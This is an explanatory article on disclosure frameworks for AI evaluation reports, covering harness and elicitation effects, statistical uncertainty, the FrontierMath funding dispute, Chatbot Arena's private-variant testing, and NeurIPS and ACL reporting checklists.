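# Transparency and responsibility frameworks for reporting AI evaluations

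## What an evaluation report is and why disclosure rules were proposed

An AI evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. An evaluation report is the tester's account of the procedure and its result. It may be a research paper, a blog post or an entry in a ranking. For the best-known models, it is often a chapter in a model report, the document that a developer publishes with a new release. Developers call these documents model cards, system cards or safety cards.

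Since the late 2010s, researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed reporting frameworks, which list what an evaluation report should disclose. They take the form of checklists, forms, standards or database schemas. The need for them is easiest to see in a claim like "the model scored 83%", the kind found in many product announcements.

### What the number leaves open

Suppose the model got 83 of the test's 100 questions right. A reader would want to know which model it was, because a provider can change or replace the model behind a product name. The minimum reporting standard in *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), which concerns language models in software engineering, includes the provider, the exact version or identifier, and the date and time of the run. These details matter most for models that researchers can use only through a company's commercial service.

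Scores can also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and settings an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four popular code libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test of 198 questions. The libraries differ in prompt wording and default temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When Epoch AI tried several combinations of prompt and temperature on one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on so small a test. Scores are more sensitive to the setup on tasks where a model uses tools. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, changing the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and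 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025.

Newer models show larger gaps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In September 2026, its makers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses, the software that runs a model through a benchmark and records its answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where it keeps only its own written notes from one turn to the next, and 98.6% on a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model. Reasoning effort also affected GPT-6 Astra's score, which was 17.5% on the standard harness at the "low" setting.

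Both of the September scores are correct. ARC Prize explains that the standard harness is for comparing models under the same minimal conditions, while the other is for measuring what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. ARC Prize has promised to publish both scores, with labels. By November 2026, its *Results* listed a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, at 100%, a score that also depends on the harness.

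The number of attempts can matter as much. Some testers count a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. A model with a 45% chance of being right on each attempt at each question would score about 83% with three attempts, since 1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83.

Testers also choose how to score a model. They may match answers against a key, run the model's code through a test suite, pay people to grade, or have a second model grade. According to Epoch AI, the choice of grading model can shift a score considerably. A score may also cover fewer problems than readers assume. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble.

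A score of 83% also needs a comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test. Readers need that description to interpret the baseline. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because people who failed a level do not count towards its baseline, the standard is higher than the average person's performance. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found a human baseline in only 32.4% of them.

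Evaluations also differ in who runs them and who pays for them. A first-party result comes from the system's own developer, and a third-party result comes from someone outside. Outsiders can still have a conflict of interest, which is a financial or other tie that could sway how they run or report an evaluation. For instance, Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models and reached some of them through the service OpenRouter. Epoch AI disclosed in its article that OpenRouter paid for the credits on its platform and that Epoch AI kept editorial control. This disclosure lets readers decide how much the funding matters.

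Without disclosure, nobody can find out why two honest results disagree, and this is a stronger reason to require it than suspicion of inflated scores. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not trace it, because testers often leave out the prompt and the temperature. Missing details do not imply inflated scores, however. Epoch AI later compared results for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most developers' scores on this test were close to its own.

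### What 83 out of 100 can show

Even with every one of these details, 100 questions are only a sample of the questions that the tester could have asked. The usual way to express the resulting uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the model's true success rate in 95% of repeated tests with fresh questions. For a count of right and wrong answers, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

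$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2N}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2N}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{4N\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}$$

Here p̂ is the observed share of correct answers, N is the number of questions, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.83 and N = 100, the formula gives 0.8178 ± 0.0733, or about 74% to 89%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes from several countries, uses the same figures and adds a second model that scores 87%, with an interval of about 79% to 92%. The two intervals mostly overlap, so the four-point lead does not show that the second model is better.

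Overlap is only a rough check, however, and two intervals can overlap a little when the difference is real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty of the difference itself. Write SE for the standard error of a score, here 3.8 points for the first model and 3.4 for the rival. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 5 points, and the interval for the rival's lead runs from −6 to +14. If they answered the same questions, the formula becomes

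$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where r is the correlation between their scores, question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so r is usually positive and the interval shrinks. With r = 0.5 it runs from −3 to +11, which still includes zero. Without the shared questions, the test would need a little over 600 items before a gap of 83 to 87 stood clear of chance. Nobody can work out r from two percentages, which is a reason to publish results for each question, or at least the correlation.

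Many reports that give error bars use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), which assumes that errors follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. At 100 questions, the simple formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a model that answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

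Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. The benchmark MGSM has 2,500 items, which are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On real data, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points with the items treated as separate and 1.62 points with the translations of each problem grouped together. A report therefore has to give the number of groups as well as the number of questions. However, Bean and colleagues found any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the papers they reviewed.

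### Who holds the missing information

Four kinds of party may owe disclosure, because each knows things the others do not. Benchmark authors know where the questions came from and how they checked the answer key. Organisers run competitions, shared tasks or leaderboards (public rankings of systems by their benchmark scores) and set the rules. They know how many entries each competitor made and which of them never appeared in public. Developers know which safeguards were active during the test and what the model had seen in training. Outside evaluators know what access the developer gave them, and on what terms. One organisation can fill several roles. ARC Prize, for example, designs a benchmark, keeps the leaderboard and runs the models itself.

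The developer's knowledge of the training data matters because that data may contain test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may recall answers it could not have worked out. Confidence intervals do not account for this because they reflect only random variation in which questions were sampled.

Readers of evaluation reports include researchers who want to repeat a test, companies choosing a model, officials deciding whether a system needs oversight, and the public. They do not all need the same details, and some details are unsafe to publish. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, and published questions about weapons could help somebody build one. The AAIMES Network therefore distinguishes what evaluators tell the public from what they share with trusted bodies such as governments, and from what they give the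 developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends an attestation in such cases, which is a statement by an independent party that it has seen the details withheld from the public.

### Good reports and good tests

Reporting a test in full does not make it a good test. A test's quality depends above all on what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether the score is evidence about the ability the test claims to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score does not predict how a model will cope with large numbers. A developer could publish every prompt, setting and answer from an AIME run, and readers would still learn little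 about the model's arithmetic with large numbers.

Conversely, a good test may be impossible for outsiders to check. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on o3, in which the company turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into one with open-ended answers. The change may well have made the test more realistic, but the score could no longer be compared with published results on the original, and readers had to rely on OpenAI to explain what it had changed. They raise a related concern about an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task, in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. The study was a controlled trial on acquiring and planning the use of biological weapons. Such a trial can be more informative than any set of questions, but it is less useful to outsiders if they cannot examine the method.

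For this reason, reporting frameworks tend to make limited claims. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or of any conclusion about risk. A high score on a reporting checklist therefore does not show that a model is safe, or even that the test was worth running. Reporting can still help improve evaluations, because readers can find a flaw in a test only if the report describes the part that contains it, and testers who know in advance that they must describe their human baseline have a reason to recruit a proper one.

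### Precedents in medicine and machine learning

Medicine faced the same problem earlier. In 1996 a group of trial researchers and editors published CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, a checklist for reporting experiments that randomly assign patients to treatments. Revised editions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) opens with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". The checklist now has 30 items, including the trial's registration, the size of each effect with its precision, and the role of funders. This edition was the first to include a separate item on authors' conflicts of interest. Hopewell and colleagues also warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality.

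There is some evidence that the CONSORT checklist improves reporting. A review of 50 studies, covering 16,604 trials, found that trials in journals that endorse the checklist reported 25 of 27 items more completely than trials in other journals. Hopewell and colleagues add that this does not prove cause, because careful journals may be more likely to endorse the checklist. The comparison with AI is also imperfect in an important way, because a medical journal can refuse a paper that lacks the required items, whereas an AI developer publishes its own model reports without needing an editor's approval.

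Machine learning researchers have proposed their own templates since 2019. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses and measured performance. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record how and why a dataset was assembled. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) examines why these templates fall short for today's general-purpose models. A datasheet describes the data rather than the model under test. The original model card predates general-purpose models. It does not link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method, and it has no dedicated section for safety tests.

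Dhar and colleagues also classified the ways evaluation reports fail, using 68 papers from 2018 to 2025. They selected papers that discuss reporting problems or propose remedies, so their list covers the kinds of failure but does not measure how common each one is. Nobody can reproduce a result when the report does not name the benchmark behind a claimed ability, omits the prompts, or does not explain how the tester scored the answers. Other results are hard to find or understand because they may be scattered over several documents, behind dead links, or written in language that only specialists follow. Failures of accountability include incomplete reporting of safety tests and known limitations, formats too inconsistent for regulators to compare companies, and the lack of a clear way for outsiders to report an error and get an answer.

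## Undisclosed funding and private testing: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

An organiser can publish every prompt and setting without disclosing who paid for a benchmark, who saw its questions in advance, or how many entries a competitor withdrew. Two disputes in early 2025 were about omissions of this kind, one involving FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the other Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote.

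### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them secret to prevent contamination. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors.

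On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was about 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, made the funding widely known. According to the post, the mathematicians had not known who was paying, and most people believed only Epoch AI would hold the questions and run the tests.

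Epoch AI confirmed most of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. The exception was a set of 50, still in preparation, for which OpenAI would receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November launch but received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

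The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI told some of them, but not systematically, and did not name OpenAI. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and wrote that openness with the mathematicians should have been a non-negotiable part of the agreement.

Whether OpenAI's access affected o3's score is a separate matter. Besiroglu wrote that the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but added that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on unseen problems. Several people who replied to the post pointed out that a company can keep a promise not to train on the problems and still test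 many small models and intermediate versions on them, keeping whatever changes raise the score. This would fit the system to the test without putting any of the problems into the training data, and competitors without the problems could not do the same.

### What the held-out problems can show

Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. Early accounts of this holdout set were confusing, since Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed while Glazer described it as under development. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements. The objection has some force, because a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, so withholding the solutions only makes misuse more expensive.

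Epoch AI went further with Tier 4, a later set of 48 exceptionally difficult problems, and withheld 20 of them from OpenAI entirely. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 it could not (50%). Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting, which here would mean doing well on familiar problems but not on new ones of the same kind. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 25% and 55% on the same two groups. On the easier Tiers 1–3, it scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had (52%) than on the others (42%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes neither difference as statistically significant.

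These comparisons are reassuring only if the two groups of problems are equally hard, and in Tier 4 they may not be. If they were, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The withheld problems are therefore probably easier, which could mask any benefit from prior access. A better check would include models from companies that have seen neither group. If OpenAI's models outperformed these models only on the problems OpenAI had seen, prior access would be the likely reason.

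Epoch AI tested a rival system from Google DeepMind under stricter conditions. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's staff entered the Tier 4 problems themselves, and that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, but it had no limit on computation, so its score is not directly comparable with those from Epoch AI's usual runs.

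Epoch AI also changed what it discloses, promising to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part and to publish such agreements without being asked. Its report on GPT-5.4 states that OpenAI has all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists further work for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the FrontierMath data, and shows that the test of Google DeepMind's system was also an engagement with its developer. The page gives amounts for most donations but none for work with companies. Epoch AI launched a successor benchmark of unsolved problems in July 2026. *About FrontierMath* discloses that Epoch AI is the benchmark's sole owner and that OpenAI was, at launch, the only buyer of the programs that check solutions.

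In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Because of the secrecy, only Epoch AI and OpenAI had the full set of problems, so few others could have found those errors. All the scores above come from the first version.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers, who later renamed the site LMArena and then Arena, turn these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model *i* a strength π_i and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

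$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Two models can therefore receive comparable scores without ever meeting, as long as shared opponents connect them.

In April 2025, an entry labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite Meta's "experimental" label, many users assumed it was the public Llama 4 Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public model was more concise and lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. The organisers published more than 2,000 of the entry's match-ups and added the public version to the site. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes their statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised "to optimize for human preference".

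### Private entries and unequal access to data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the leaderboard covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. Most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They found that some providers had tested many variants of a model under code names and then published a score for only one.

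To count these private entries, the authors collected 5,800 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had built them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google, plus another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model can misstate its maker, and Meta's may not be typical because the company was preparing to launch Llama 4.

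Private entries also give providers data, because a provider that connects its own model to the site can record every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Sampling rates contributed to the gap. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of match-ups, against 3.3% for the small company Reka. The organisers had also all but stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were retired somewhat more often than proprietary ones (88–89% against 80%), but this difference was much smaller than the one in sampling.

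"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on whether training with Arena data helps, using three copies of one model trained on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, which uses 500 prompts from the site and another AI model as judge, their win rates against a fixed opponent were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. Repetition may be one reason for the gain, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

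Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and shifted the mix of tasks halfway through. When they retired one model at that point, the final order changed, because its score still reflected the old mix. Arena's mix shifts too, with Russian prompts growing from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

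### How much the best of several entries gains

Private testing can raise a published score even if none of the variants is better than the others. Suppose a provider enters N variants with the same true score θ, each measured with a standard error of σ, and publishes only the highest result. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the expected published score is

$$E[\max] = \theta + \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

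where φ is the density of the standard normal curve and Φ(z) is the chance of a value below z. Inside the integral, one entry lands at z and the other N − 1 fall below it, and the factor N appears because any of the entries could be the highest. For 10 entries the expected gain is about 1.5 standard errors, and for 27 it is about 2.

A standard error shrinks as the number of votes grows. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents n times without ties, the standard error is roughly (400 / ln 10) × 2/√n, or 347/√n. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

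| Private entries | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain in points, 1,000 votes each | Gain in points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested the simplest case on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied to the audit that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, since 17 points is about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. But it does not address the complaint, because a provider that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

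The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. The audit's simulated gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its main text. Arena pointed out that such results depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the authors had chosen. Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena's figure is therefore more realistic for equally good variants.

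Arena added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If a provider chose its entry after n₀ votes and n₁ more follow, the bias in the combined score shrinks to n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of its original size. A gain of 22 points after 1,000 votes would fall to about 7 after another 2,000. The organiser could remove the gain immediately by discarding the earlier votes.

However, new votes remove only the effect of luck. When the variants really differ, the provider can pick the one that Arena's voters like best, and the advantage lasts even as new votes come in. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps providers find their best model. That argument holds when the provider then releases that model, but Meta did not release its experimental Maverick.

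### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It disputed the audit's figure for the share of open models too, giving 40.9% instead of 8.8%. The audit's figure covers only fully open-source models, however, and adding its 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

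Arena responded to criticism about secrecy by pointing to its published March 2024 policy on unreleased models. There, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, promised to list only models that outsiders could use. Willison considered this defence irrelevant because, if companies can enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best, the public never sees the other scores.

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood in October 2026.

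| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the provider, which may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number; testing is "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
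| Choose match-ups so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena adopted a rule that addresses the Maverick problem. A provider that wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. If Arena collected the votes before release, it also labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned a threshold of 2,000 new votes for models chosen from more than 10 parallel tests, but the current rule contains no numbers.

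Other commitments have become less specific. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but the current rules mention only "a fraction of the data". The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, said that new and leading models might appear more often. Arena has since removed that explanation, perhaps because the practice changed. Arena states that it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. This protects the ranking, but frequently shown models still receive extra prompts.

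### What the organisers would have had to disclose

Readers of FrontierMath results needed to know who funded the benchmark, which developers had the problem statements, which had the solutions, how many of each they had, and what they had agreed not to do with them. Epoch AI now publishes most of this. The mathematicians needed the information before they decided whether to contribute, and the public needed it when the first scores came out. Benchmark creators should also disclose any contract that forbids them from naming a funder, because otherwise readers cannot tell a confidential sponsor from no sponsor.

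For Chatbot Arena, the most important disclosure is how many private variants were tested for each published score and how many votes each variant received. A reader could then estimate how much luck raised the published score, as in the table above, even if the variants' own scores stayed private. This would be a compromise between Arena's practice and Singh and colleagues' demand that every score be disclosed, and it would reveal less about unreleased products than full disclosure. Readers would also need the number of withdrawn entries, confirmation that the tested and released models match, and a record of how often each model appeared and when the organisers retired it.

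As Arena explains to its users, AI companies test many variants privately anyway. But a company that chooses a variant using some other test cannot pick the one with the luckiest Arena score.

Leaderboards that combine many datasets should disclose how they combine them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. It assumes that this training makes the model the top scorer on those datasets and doesn't affect its scores on the others. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats, averaged over the tasks. The mean win rate is harder to rig, but it also depends on which models are on the leaderboard, so an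 organiser that uses it has more reason to disclose when it adds or removes models.

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, recruited through one university department and personal contacts, a sample too small to show how common their views are. Most distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations to choose a model. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so some of this distrust was a first impression. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use, and the paper also recommends disclosing who the voters are. Neither was among the audit's five recommendations.

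## Disclosure rules for paper authors and competition organisers

Academic conferences choose which papers to publish and which competitions to host, so they can make disclosure a condition of both.

Authors must complete a checklist when they submit a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, or to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several of the main conferences on language technology.

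### What authors must report about their experiments

The NeurIPS 2026 paper template contains 16 questions. Authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers, and their final version appears with the published paper.

About half the questions concern experiments. Authors state whether their main claims match their results, and whether a reader could reproduce the main experiments from the paper, with or without the code. If they give error bars, they should explain how they calculated them and name the source of variation, such as random starting values or the choice of test data. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs left out of the paper.

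ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for ACL conferences, uses the Responsible NLP (natural language processing) checklist. The checklist's developers drew largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two earlier lists for language research. Authors who answer "yes" to a question must name the section of the paper that contains the information.

| Topic | NeurIPS, 2026 | ACL Responsible NLP checklist |
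|---|---|---|
| Settings | Training and test details, and how the authors chose them | Experimental setup, the search for good settings and the best values found |
| Uncertainty | Error bars or significance tests for the main claims, with method and assumptions | Summary statistics, and whether a score is a maximum, a mean or a single run |
| Computation | Hardware and time for each run, an estimated total, and any extra computation behind unreported runs | Model size, hardware and total budget for all experiments, including unreported ones |
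| Code and software | Open code and data, with the exact command to run | Versions and settings of existing packages |
| People | Instructions, pay and ethics approval | Instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics approval and annotators' demographics |

The ACL item on uncertainty addresses the problem that private testing caused at Chatbot Arena. An author who reports the best of ten runs must say so. Both lists also require the computing budget to include abandoned experiments, which readers would otherwise never hear about.

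Neither checklist has a question about who funded the work or about contamination, which were also issues in the FrontierMath dispute. NeurIPS has also defined "N/A" as both "not applicable" and "not available", so a reader needs the justification to tell whether an experiment never took place or its details are missing.

### What happens to a paper that answers "no"

NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if its checklist is missing, but answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not grounds for rejection. The NeurIPS template gives the example of authors who leave out error bars because the extra runs would take too much compute. ACL Rolling Review treats "no" answers the same way, and rejects without review only submissions that systematically fail to give section numbers or justifications.

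NeurIPS makes two partial exceptions. It warns authors that reviewers will view a "no" unfavourably on the question about claims or the one about reproducing the main results. Authors may withhold code unless it is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

NeurIPS chose this leniency because it wanted the checklist, introduced in 2021, to place little burden on authors and to draw their attention to issues they might have missed. A harsher rule would also give authors a reason to answer "yes" falsely. The drawback is that a conference can accept a paper with large gaps in its reporting, as long as the authors admit to them.

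NeurIPS has stricter rules for benchmark papers, which have their own track, renamed "Evaluations & Datasets" in 2026. Under its call for papers, authors must release code at submission if their main contribution is something other people will run, such as a benchmark suite. Reviewers must be able to open the data and code without contacting the authors, and NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if they cannot.

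A new dataset also needs a Croissant file, a description in a standard format that software can read. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) now requires this file to cover the dataset's limitations, likely biases and intended use. Software can check whether these fields exist, and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines report that soon after the deadline the organisers rejected papers that clearly fell short. Reviewers then judge whether the entries are meaningful, and placeholder text can still lead to rejection.

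The call requires code for benchmark suites, but the guidelines for papers on benchmark design only "strongly" encourage it and let reviewers judge the authors' reasons for not providing it. The rule is stricter for evaluation tools, where reviewers should reject a paper without code unless the justification is convincing.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) is the largest study of checklist responses. It covers 10,405 submissions to four ACL-family conferences in 2020 and 2021, which used an earlier checklist with 19 items. To estimate the checklist's effect, it compares the answers for accepted papers with a hand count of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Reporting was higher in the later papers for 8 of the 10 items that could be compared, including computing efficiency and summary statistics.

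The comparison is biased towards the checklist, however, because the later figures are authors' own claims and the earlier ones are not. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 27.7%. In the ACL data, 45.9% claimed to link to code. If those authors overstated in the same proportion, the true share was about 33%.

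Magnusson and colleagues also found almost no change between the four conferences, so any improvement seems to have come at the start and then stopped. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but this does not mean the checklist helped them, since careful researchers probably both report more and do better work. Nearly one in eleven papers with new data neither shared the data nor described how the authors collected it, yet the conferences still accepted 28.9% of these, compared with 39.4% of all papers.

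*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) avoids the problem of self-reporting by examining the papers themselves. It tracks seven details, including the hardware used, in papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Reporting was already improving before the conferences introduced checklists, and only 15 of the 35 trends (seven details at each of five conferences) rose faster afterwards. Hardware reporting was the exception, increasing at all five conferences and steeply at NeurIPS.

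This is the best available evidence on the question, and it is discouraging. It is a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot show what authors would have done without a checklist. The reporting rate also cannot rise much for details that most papers already report. But a large effect from checklists should have appeared in more than 15 of the 35 trends.

Checklists have had better results in biomedicine. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) cites a review of 943 biomedical articles in which mandatory checklists raised the reporting of essential methods by 65%. Perhaps journals enforce their checklists more strictly than conferences, which have to decide on thousands of papers by a fixed date.

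All of these studies measure reporting. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) points out that most research on checklists measures only reporting and never tests whether fuller reports help anyone repeat the work.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of checklists argue that authors fill them in to get past the submission form, without changing the research or even thinking about the questions. Some data supports this. Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with "yes" to every item had a lower acceptance rate than the trend predicted, probably because some authors couldn't skip the compulsory form and ticked everything instead. Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024) observe in *ACL Ready* that authors often complete the ACL checklist at the last moment, when it is too late to run another experiment.

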